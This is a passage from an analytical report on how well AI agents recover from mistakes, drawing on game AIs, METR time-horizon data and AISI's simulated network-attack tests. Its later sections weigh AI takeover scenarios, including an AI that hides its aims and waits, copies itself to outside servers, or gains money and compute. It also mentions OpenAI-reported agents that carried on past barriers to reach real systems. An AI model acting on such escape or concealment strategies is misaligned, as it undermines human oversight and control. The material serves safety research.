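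Another test compared ways of choosing training opponents. Plain self-play produced a rating of 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with games against difficult past opponents. But with plain self-play, the program's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% with the mixture. Ratings alone would not have shown this difference, much as matches between poker programs did not show how much a suitable opponent could win from them.

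The league also discarded some brittle strategies. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* reports that early agents favoured quick surprise attacks, which work well against an unprepared opponent but are risky otherwise. Later agents invested more in their economies. Rock Paper Shotgun's interview *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes how AlphaStar repaired a specific weakness by using a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. Vinyals credited this especially to the exploiters, which would attack through any gap left open.

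### AlphaStar's games against humans

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. TLO was not playing his specialist race (one of three sides with different units). The program could also see every visible part of the map at once, while the humans had to move a camera.

DeepMind chose the agents for these matches from the league and never used the same one twice, so a weakness that MaNa or TLO noticed in one game might not exist in the next. The 5–0 scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a human could learn to beat a single agent.

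MaNa then won a live exhibition game against a new prototype that also had to use a camera. He kept flying a transport with a few soldiers to AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army back to defend, and MaNa picked up his soldiers and left. This kept AlphaStar from attacking while MaNa built a stronger army, which eventually won the game.

The game shows that a policy can recalculate constantly and still repeat a mistake. Bringing the army home may have been reasonable against one raid, but it was a poor response to a long series of them. AlphaStar's network had a memory of the earlier raids but had not learned to use it to change its defence.

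This was only one game, and the prototype had trained for just seven days. Still, DeepMind's internal ratings put the camera version almost level with the version that used no camera. Any serious weakness the prototype had against repeated raids had not shown up in league games.

The final version of AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's official online service, with a camera view and a limit of 22 actions every five seconds. Its three agents, one for each race, played 30 games each and finished in the Grandmaster league, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The best of the three had a rating of 6,275, slightly below TLO's 6,336. So it reached the level of a good professional, but these games don't show that it could consistently beat the best humans.

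AlphaStar's results in public play also don't show whether it could cope with an opponent who had studied it, as Vinyals and colleagues point out. It played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the service, so humans had little chance to try the same trick twice. The researchers ended an earlier round of testing because players had discovered which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. Anonymity gave a fairer measure of ordinary strength, but it removed the conditions under which MaNa had won. In DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa still said he could spot some of the system's weaknesses.

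### Learning from one game to the next

Neither program learned from its games against humans, and neither project had an equivalent of Libratus's overnight repairs. OpenAI Five trained only on self-play, and the AlphaStar agents that played online were fixed copies. Each program's memory covered only the current game, so a human who found a good trick could try it again in a later game, and the program would have no record of the first attempt.

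This gave humans an advantage in a long series, but the results are mixed. Team Secret won after losing its first game, MaNa won after losing five, and one Arena team won ten times. But Five won all twelve of its listed games from October 2018 on, in four series of two to four games, and OG lost its second game much faster than its first. If Five still had a weakness that humans could have exploited reliably, these professional teams did not find it in the few games they played.

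Such programs are commonly described as brilliant at execution but poor at adapting. That description therefore fits the 2017 bot and MaNa's opponent better than the final version of Five. Even in 2018, Five often stayed competitive for a long time before it lost. More training removed many of its weaknesses but did not enable it to learn during a match. A human opponent may find it hard to distinguish a program with very few weaknesses from one that adapts.

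### Missing data on comebacks

Neither Berner and colleagues nor Vinyals and colleagues report how often their programs won from behind. A win rate of 99.4% could mean many recoveries or hardly any setbacks. The thousands of abandoned Arena games make it harder to tell which, because people usually gave up when Five was already ahead.

DeepMind released recordings of all AlphaStar's online games, which could support a better test. Researchers could estimate each side's chances of winning minute by minute and count how often AlphaStar won after its chances fell to, say, 20%. They would need a separate model trained on many human games, since AlphaStar's own estimates might miss the setbacks that matter most. The final version's ninety games would give only a rough answer, especially if AlphaStar rarely fell that far behind.

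These results also date from 2018 and 2019, and newer agents may recover or adapt better. The more recent Generals.io program described earlier still lost a substantial share of its games to the two strongest humans.

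## Whether AI agents recover from errors outside closed games

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar trained in exact copies of the games they were later tested in. A robot or an AI system doing office work can't do that, because nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world or for a company's computer network. Such a system may also have only a rough estimate of its situation.

### A racing drone that had not learned to crash

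*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races around a real course using only its own camera and motion sensors. Swift raced three human champions, one at a time, over three laps of a seven-gate course. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

Swift follows a policy, a neural network trained in simulation that turns the drone's estimated position and speed into flight commands many times a second. Kaufmann and colleagues compared it with older methods, including some that follow a path computed in advance. In a perfect simulation, where the drone's exact position was known, the older methods did about as well as Swift or better. When the simulation included realistic errors, their performance collapsed, and the path-following ones were especially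 sensitive. Swift coped because the researchers had measured how real flights differed from simulated ones and added those differences to its training.

Swift coped less well with larger errors. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision, four with the opponent and four with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. The rules let a pilot continue after a crash if the drone can still fly, and human pilots can hit something at full speed and still finish. Swift's developers had not trained it to do this. Some of the eight crashes may have left the drone unable to fly, in which case training it to recover would not have helped.

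Swift also had no information about its opponent, so it aimed for the shortest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. The human pilots slowed down when they had a clear lead. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift may have taken too much risk when leading and too little when trailing. The chess and Go programmers had to solve a similar problem before their programs played well when they were behind.

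### Language models that read their own mistakes

Most recent AI agents are language models working in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, reads the result and chooses again. After a blunder, a chess engine searches from the new position and doesn't need a record of how it got there. By contrast, a language model's context, the text it reads before each new step, usually contains its earlier actions, including its mistakes.

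Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes one way recovery can go wrong. The model was playing a Pokémon game, in which the player leads a team of creatures through battles and mazes. When the team was close to defeat, the model's reasoning repeatedly mentioned the need to heal or escape, and for long stretches it stopped using a route-finding tool it had used before. It still finished the game, but the game is forgiving because a defeated player loses only some money and continues from a safe place.

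Backlund and Petersson found less recovery in Vending-Bench (2025), a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Every model they tried went off course in some runs, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order. Some runs turned into long loops of irrelevant activity, from which the models rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the context filling up, so a shortage of memory probably wasn't the cause.

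Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of past mistakes directly. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy per turn would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

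The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The models made more new errors as that share rose. When the earlier answers were all correct, larger models handled a long history much better than smaller ones, and the largest were still nearly perfect on turn 100. Errors in the history made even the largest models less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

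"Thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, did not have this problem. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This doesn't show that the models repaired earlier errors, though, because the researchers scored each addition separately. A model could get every new addition right and still report a wrong total because it hadn't corrected an old mistake.

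When asked to check their earlier work, some models did better at first but then used up their context on checking. The thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. Deletion works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, much as a chess position does, but many real tasks depend on details from much earlier.

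Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs from three agent tests that were more realistic. By their own judgement, about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures involved something similar, such as an agent repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. Because they read only failed runs, these estimates leave out runs in which an agent made a mistake and fixed it.

### A half-life for AI agents

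The most widely quoted measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people between a second and 30 hours. They gave each AI agent about eight attempts at each task and fitted a curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80%. Only the final result of a run counts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that the horizon therefore already reflects the agent's ability to repair its mistakes during a run.

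The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however far it has got. (He measures the minutes in human time.) Success then declines like radioactivity. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

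2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise.

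Ord saw the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the shape of the curve, because better recovery can lengthen the horizon without changing that shape. In the ten-step calculation at the start of this report, an agent that can repair nine failures in ten is equally likely to get through each step, so it also fails at a constant rate. With a 0.9 chance of success per attempt, it would have an even chance of completing about 63 steps, compared with six or seven for an agent that can repair nothing. But the ratio between the two horizons would be 0.32 for both agents.

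### The revision of 2026

Later figures fitted the proposal less well. METR (2026) first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's first estimate was 27 minutes.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a slightly more general formula, the Weibull distribution. It can be written as

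2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* describes how the hazard rate changes. At *k* = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model and also for the humans who had attempted the tasks. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He put *k* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values would mean for agents and humans with the same 50% horizon.

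| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard rate helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.15 for the agents and 0.05 for the humans. A ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.48, which is between the values for the two groups. Yet when Hamilton fitted the formula to all the results for Opus 4.5, its *k* was similar to that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who thought noise might explain it.

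Hamilton tentatively took the falling hazard rates as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go, and the lower human value as a sign that people correct errors better. METR's curve, which has a different shape, fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but their estimates for short tasks differ greatly. According to Ord, the 99% horizon from the Weibull formula is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve.

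### Why the ratio doesn't show recovery

Hamilton estimated how the hazard rate changes over time by comparing short tasks with long ones, without tracking whether individual runs became less likely to fail as they went on. The hazard rate can therefore appear to fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord had warned in 2025.

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but the rate depends on the kind of task. At every task length, its half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%.

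| Length of task | Success on the easier kind | Success on the harder kind | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 98% | 52% | 80% |
| 4 hours 46 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% |

These made-up numbers almost exactly reproduce METR's first figures for Opus 4.5, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. Nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind.

Real results show a similar division. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every one of these tasks, it would have succeeded six times in a row on only one task in 64. So success depended heavily on the task, and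 many of the failures would probably have recurred on a second attempt. The same goes for the human figures, because they combine people of different ability.

METR's method also affects the ratio. It fits one two-parameter curve to each agent's results on tasks of all lengths, so a few surprising failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model. Counting all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes almost doubled its 80% horizon but reduced its 50% horizon, the headline figure, from 12 hours to 9.

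The next table shows how much the ratio can change for the same model. The corrected figures for Opus 4.6 account for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks.

| Model and analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first published | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported in March 2026 | about 55 min | about 20 min | 0.36 |
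| Claude Opus 4.5, first published | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's usual curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected, same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |

The two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall on opposite sides of 0.32. The March 2026 figures, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports for METR's original set of tasks, came after METR fixed a mistake that made all its curves slightly too flat. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is well below 0.32 in each analysis, so a constant hazard rate across all tasks looks wrong for that model, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

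Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give two more reasons not to conclude much from one model's ratio. A curve with the same slope for every agent predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes do, as METR had also found. With a shared slope, every agent has the same ratio by construction, so the data give little evidence that some agents recover better than others on long tasks. They also found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. An 80% horizon in that range, like the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, could therefore change a lot after a small change in the success rate.

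The samples are small as well. The first estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original set. The larger set released in January 2026 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that people had been timed on only five of them, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

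A direct measurement would need to record when an agent makes a mistake, whether it notices, and whether the run still succeeds. *The Ineliminable Anchor* recommends that evaluators also count correct answers that an agent changes to wrong ones while trying to correct itself. Evaluators cannot work out either measure from a success rate.

### What changed in the failed runs

Kwa and colleagues at METR read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released a year later, and sorted them by the main reason for failure.

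| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

In failed runs, GPT-4 often got stuck repeating something that didn't work, and o1 seldom did. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons have grown, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better use of tools. Their evidence for this is much more direct than the ratio between horizons, but it covers only failed runs by two models that are now old. It doesn't show how many mistakes o1 repaired in successful runs, or how much of the growth in horizons came from repairing mistakes rather than making fewer.

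Half of o1's failures came from giving up, which is also a failure to recover. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, because it had solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. Kwa and colleagues also observed that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. These agents may not find out that they have made a mistake, much as KataGo did not detect that its ring of stones was in danger.

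Hamilton found that *k* hardly changed as models improved, which would conflict with METR's view only if *k* measured recovery. An agent that gets better at repairing every kind of mistake will fail less often at every stage, and Hamilton did find that the overall hazard rate had fallen a great deal.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test that comes closer to the long chains of steps in the argument about takeover. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company's computer network, with 32 steps spread over about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI built it because its earlier tests measured skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps.

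Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack, in spring 2026. The table gives the number of complete attacks in each set of ten attempts.

| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

The first two results appear in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the later two come from AISI. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. Models that anyone can download were some way behind. The best of them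 in AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2, got about as far through "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5 had.

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete three or fewer of ten attacks about one time in six. Still, any success at all implies high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing the chain 30% of the time would require a 96.3% chance of getting through each one, and 60% would require 98.4%. These per-step chances correspond to *P* in the ten-step calculation, the chance of eventually getting through a step, including after repairs.

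The completion rates don't show whether an agent rarely errs or errs often and tries again. Computing reports that Mythos Preview did better when AISI allowed it more computation. This could be because extra attempts at a difficult step often work, but more computation also gives a model more room to reason before it acts. In its first test, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of the 220 steps it completed across ten attempts, so the other seven must have reached about step 18 on average. If every step had been equally likely to fail, those seven would have ended around step 12 on average. A few hard steps late in the chain, or chance, could explain the difference.

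AISI stressed that these were controlled tests in which the model received explicit instructions and network access. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert staff and make the next one harder, which is the penalty for delay that titotal emphasises. Success in the simulation is therefore better evidence that an agent can sustain a long chain of work than that it could recover after being noticed. There is also some evidence of persistence outside simulations. OpenAI reported incidents in 2026 in which agents being tested or trained carried on after a barrier blocked them and reached real computer systems.

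## What carries over from closed games to an AI's plans in the world

None of the evidence so far combines a very capable system, a serious setback and people free to respond however they like. AISI's simulated company had no staff to alert, and the chess bots that recovered from a missing knight played opponents who could only move pieces. Writers on AI takeover have therefore argued by analogy, most often from chess.

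### Predicting the winner without the moves

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. As titotal reports the argument, Miles saw no point in working out the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) likewise expect superintelligences to defeat humans as easily as programs beat the best chess players. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, an observer can be sure of the result without being able to guess the moves. A surprising move by a much stronger player reveals a consequence of the rules that the observer hadn't worked out, but gives no reason to doubt who will win.

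In chess, this confidence rests on a huge number of game results. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story about an amateur who distrusts ratings, explains why ratings work. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third too. Nobody has a comparable record of struggles for control of the world. Even in chess, a rating by itself predicts only the results of games that start from an even position.

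In the story, a visiting master turns down the amateur's offer to team up, because chess is a smaller universe than the Earth and one player can be better at all of it. In a larger universe, the weaker side is more likely to know something useful that the stronger side doesn't. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* replies that a player can win despite such gaps in its knowledge. Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions that a beginner understands, and it still beats everyone. But KataGo's losses show that such a gap can lose games once an opponent learns to steer play into it.

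Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book doesn't conclusively settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### The price of a queen

titotal's objection is that Miles's argument proves too much. It would also imply that Stockfish reliably beats an amateur who starts a queen ahead, which it didn't. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and computers. titotal adds that people working with a less intelligent but controllable AI might defeat a more intelligent one. titotal doesn't claim to know what would count as a queen in such a conflict, except that it would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles when heavily outnumbered.

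Critics replied that Stockfish was a poor choice for the test because nobody had built it to play at odds. Leela's developers later built bots for odds games, which make it possible to check an earlier forecast. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, and concluded that AlphaZero without its queen would play like someone rated 1500. It said that a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" AlphaZero at those odds. By the Elo formula, the grandmaster would score 99.7%.

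| Engine without its queen | Rating of an evenly matched human |
|---|---|
| Forecast for AlphaZero | 1500 |
| Stockfish 14, from titotal's ten games | roughly 700 |
| Leela bot, blitz | close to 2400 |
| Leela bot, classical time limit | below 2000 |

The Stockfish figure is crude because it comes from ten games and titotal's own estimate of their rating. The blitz figure follows from a remark by the Leela Chess Zero project that a human must be nearly as strong as an international master to break even. The last figure is an inference from the operators' estimate that a player rated about 2000 would break even at two-knight odds, and from their view that a queen is a larger handicap than two knights.

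The forecast was badly wrong for fast games. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman reports that a player who was probably a strong grandmaster scored 20% against the queen-odds bot at bullet speed, and that the best score by anyone with at least ten games was almost 35%. Kaufman also reports that Nakamura drew a bullet match. Humans do better with more time. Father (2025) quotes Kaufman's report that the international master Levy Rozman won 3–2 with five minutes per player plus three seconds a move. The grandmaster in the forecast would probably still score at least 95% at a classical time limit.

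These results don't strictly refute the forecast, because it named no time limit and concerned AlphaZero, which nobody had prepared for odds games. But they do show how unreliable such estimates are. Without a queen, one superhuman engine is some 800 points weaker than the forecast, and another, in blitz, is about 900 points stronger. Estimates of what armies and power stations would be worth against an AI lack the centuries of experience with handicaps and the exact rating scale that chess players had.

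*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing Leela to people who feel sure that structural advantages beat intelligence in a conflict. This is reasonable, because many of them would lose from positions they consider trivially won. But the author doesn't base the case against controlling AI on chess, and mostly agrees with supporters of control about how plausible it is that an AI of nearly human ability would escape. The author instead doubts that people could easily tell good AI research from research that only looks good, and expects that they would keep making an AI cleverer when it failed to solve the problem they had set it.

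A material advantage helps only a player who knows how to use it, so an extra knight does little for a beginner. Some of titotal's critics think humans are closer to beginners than to masters at running the world. If so, human armies and power stations would protect people less than titotal assumes. Nobody knows where humans stand on that scale, because there is no stronger player to compare them with.

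### Whether skill pays off over years

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence gives much advantage in long-term strategy. They compare strategy to weather forecasting, where elaborate models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days but by less over longer periods. They also cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. But the scores cover only the human range, and they partly reflect whom company boards choose to hire.

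The argument from unpredictability is strongest against a plan fixed in advance. An agent that replans after every surprise only has to do well over the period it can foresee, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at tasks of that length. Chess engines win this way without searching to the end of the game, but their evaluations of positions come from millions of finished games. An AI trying to take over would have no finished takeovers to learn from, so it might recover competently from each setback and still get no closer to taking over.

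A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so doubts about such strategies in general don't rule out a takeover.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a paper with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes tasks in which humans are limited by computing power, such as chess, from those limited by knowledge, such as medical research, and those with limits of their own, such as writing. Narayanan thinks "most tasks aren't like chess". In the paper, Narayanan and Kapoor add that in many fields some error is unavoidable and humans are already close to that minimum. They also treat power, the ability to change one's surroundings, as more important than intelligence.

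*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers with examples from two fields where human performance was not near an unavoidable limit. Predictions of protein structure stayed at about 40% accuracy until AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI systems have begun to prove theorems that people had worked on for years. The essay also argues that the paper's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. It responds to the paper's discussion of power by pointing out that powerful people hire physicists.

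These examples weaken the claim that humans are near the limit in most fields. They are less informative about recovery in a conflict, because a protein doesn't change its shape in response to the program, and an attempted proof can fail any number of times without consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. One of these, that people can keep AI under control without giving it the right goals, bears directly on recovery.

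### Rules, practice and the opponent's mistakes

A chess program has the exact rules and position. Kasparov (2017), the former world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, contrasts the strict rules and clear goal of chess with business, education and investing, which lack both. Without exact rules, an AI can't check a repair to its plan by calculation alone, and it may not detect that it needs one. This makes recovery harder than in chess, but it also makes things harder for humans, so the effect on the balance between AI and humans is less certain.

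The loss of practice more clearly counts against the AI. Barak and Edelman note that a program can return to a chess position as often as it likes and try a different move, which is impossible in the real world. They add that when an AI gets a reward only at the end, and any action may lead to a dead end, its chance of learning anything useful can fall exponentially with the number of actions. As a made-up example, if each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 36% of attempts lasting 20 actions reach the reward, but only 0.6% of attempts lasting 100 actions do. Leela's developers could start every training game a knight down, but nobody can start an AI from the week after it is discovered and let it practise a million times.

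An AI could still rehearse parts of a plan, such as breaking into simulated networks, and it might repair other kinds of failure with skills it learned on ordinary work. People facing a first takeover attempt would also lack the kind of practice that Xiong had against the queen-odds bots. According to Leela Chess Zero, he said his many earlier games against them had helped him win the queen-for-knight prize.

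Leela's recoveries also depended on a model of human mistakes. A language model is trained on far more information about human behaviour, including accounts of frauds, wars and bureaucratic failures, which should help it predict errors. But the best material for Leela was many games against humanlike play at the same odds, and no equivalent exists for institutions that discover a hostile AI. Leela learned from the average player and doesn't adapt to its individual opponent. An AI that did would be harder to stop than the odds games suggest. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about how much greater intelligence helps, at least with manipulation, and point out that it doesn't help an adult much in persuading a child to give up a toy.

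### What the other side can do

An engine in a lost position can keep playing until the game ends, and its opponent can't win by switching it off. Many of Leela's comebacks needed dozens of moves. Outside a game, people who notice a hostile system while they still control its hardware may be able to shut it down at once. The chance that a failure is fatal, *f*, could therefore be far higher than in chess.

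The lack of a fixed end also puts humans at a disadvantage. Checkmate settles a game for good, but shutting down one dangerous system doesn't prevent somebody from building another. Sceptics multiply probabilities across the steps of an AI's plan, and the same calculation applies to the human defence. If people had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would have only about a 60% chance of stopping all of ten attempts.

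A human in an odds game also has to play alone. The organisers in Jerusalem ruled out computer help for good reason, since anyone who could copy Stockfish's moves would almost certainly win from a knight up. People defending themselves against an AI could use other AIs, bring in allies, pass new laws or disconnect machines. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans using AI tools that have only short-term goals.

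*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses chess history to argue against the idea of human-machine teams. After 1997 Kasparov promoted games between such teams, and until at least 2017 he argued that they were stronger than the best computer alone. The essay says humans stopped being useful to these teams around 2013. Barak and Edelman mention the same history and presume that the tournaments stopped because the human had become superfluous. This history shows that human judgement adds little to a superhuman engine's moves. The situation titotal has in mind is closer to a human with an engine and an extra knight, and the history doesn't show that such a team would lose. The outcome would then depend on whether the helping AI is capable enough and does what people want.

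The AI could also add players to its side by copying itself, or by paying or persuading people. It has no reason to respect the rules, which a chess engine can't break. Humans have the same freedom, and early on it probably favours them because they control the hardware and the law. Their advantage would shrink if the AI gained money and computers of its own.

Humans can also recover from setbacks. Narayanan recommends resilience, meaning policies that help a society absorb shocks and adapt, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes it as the approach to both potentially catastrophic risks and more diffuse ones. The odds results measure how well the engine recovers, so they are little evidence of how well a society would. A resilient society could lose several exchanges with an AI and still keep control. But resilience doesn't help after an irreversible loss such as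 human extinction.

An AI may find physical losses easier to reverse than the loss of a knight in chess. Software survives the destruction of a computer if it has been copied elsewhere, and lost money can be regained. It is much harder to undo what people have learned about the AI's aims.

### Secrets, inventions and the choice of moment

titotal accepts that hidden information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. One reader of titotal's post gave an example from strategy games, in which designers often give the computer player large extra resources at the harder settings and good humans still beat it. Another argument compares games by how much room they leave for strategy. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a competent human. In chess it wins, but a large enough handicap stops it. If the value of skill keeps growing with the richness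 of the game, the world would reward skill more than chess does.

The games with hidden information described earlier don't show a simple trend of this kind. DeepNash sometimes lost at Stratego to a much weaker program, and the strongest humans still won many of their games against the Generals.io program. Hidden information helps a player who can deceive, but it also adds luck, which tends to help whoever is behind. That could be the AI after a setback, or humans facing a much more capable AI.

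Board games have no equivalent of new technology. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* observes that AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning at chess and rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. But the rules of chess fit on a page, and people had studied the game intensively. An invention could matter much more in biology or computing. It would probably require experiments, which even a superintelligence would run, according to the same article. An AI that needed an invention to recover from a setback would have to run those experiments while people were looking for the AI.

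Critics' best answer to titotal is that an AI could choose when to begin a conflict. In an odds game, the engine has to start a piece down. An AI that expected to lose an open conflict could behave well and wait. Another of titotal's readers argued that a superintelligence would never let humans learn of a fight before it had made sure of winning. On this view, humans would almost never catch an AI early.

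Waiting carries risks too. If there were a 1% chance each month that people discovered the AI's aims or replaced it, the chance of either happening within two years would be 21%. People might also use the time to strengthen their defences, or another AI might act first. The AI would also have to judge when it was strong enough. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% in games it was about to lose. An AI that acts only when it estimates that success is almost certain will act too early if it makes similar errors, and it may then have no plan for the setback.

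### A lost knight and a discovered attempt

If White loses a knight on move 12, the remaining pieces on both sides still move as before. Black was already trying as hard as possible to checkmate White. The loss makes every later move harder for White, but only because the knight is gone.

Suppose an AI needs ten steps to escape human control, and staff catch it during the third, which is copying itself to an outside server. They can cut its network access, search other machines, warn other companies and stop relying on its work. Any later step that depended on access or trust becomes harder, even if it had nothing to do with the server. People who had treated the AI as a tool may begin to treat it as an opponent. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a passage on this from *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. A red team, which plays the attacker in a safety test, can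 learn from a failure and try again, but an AI that gets caught is probably much worse off.

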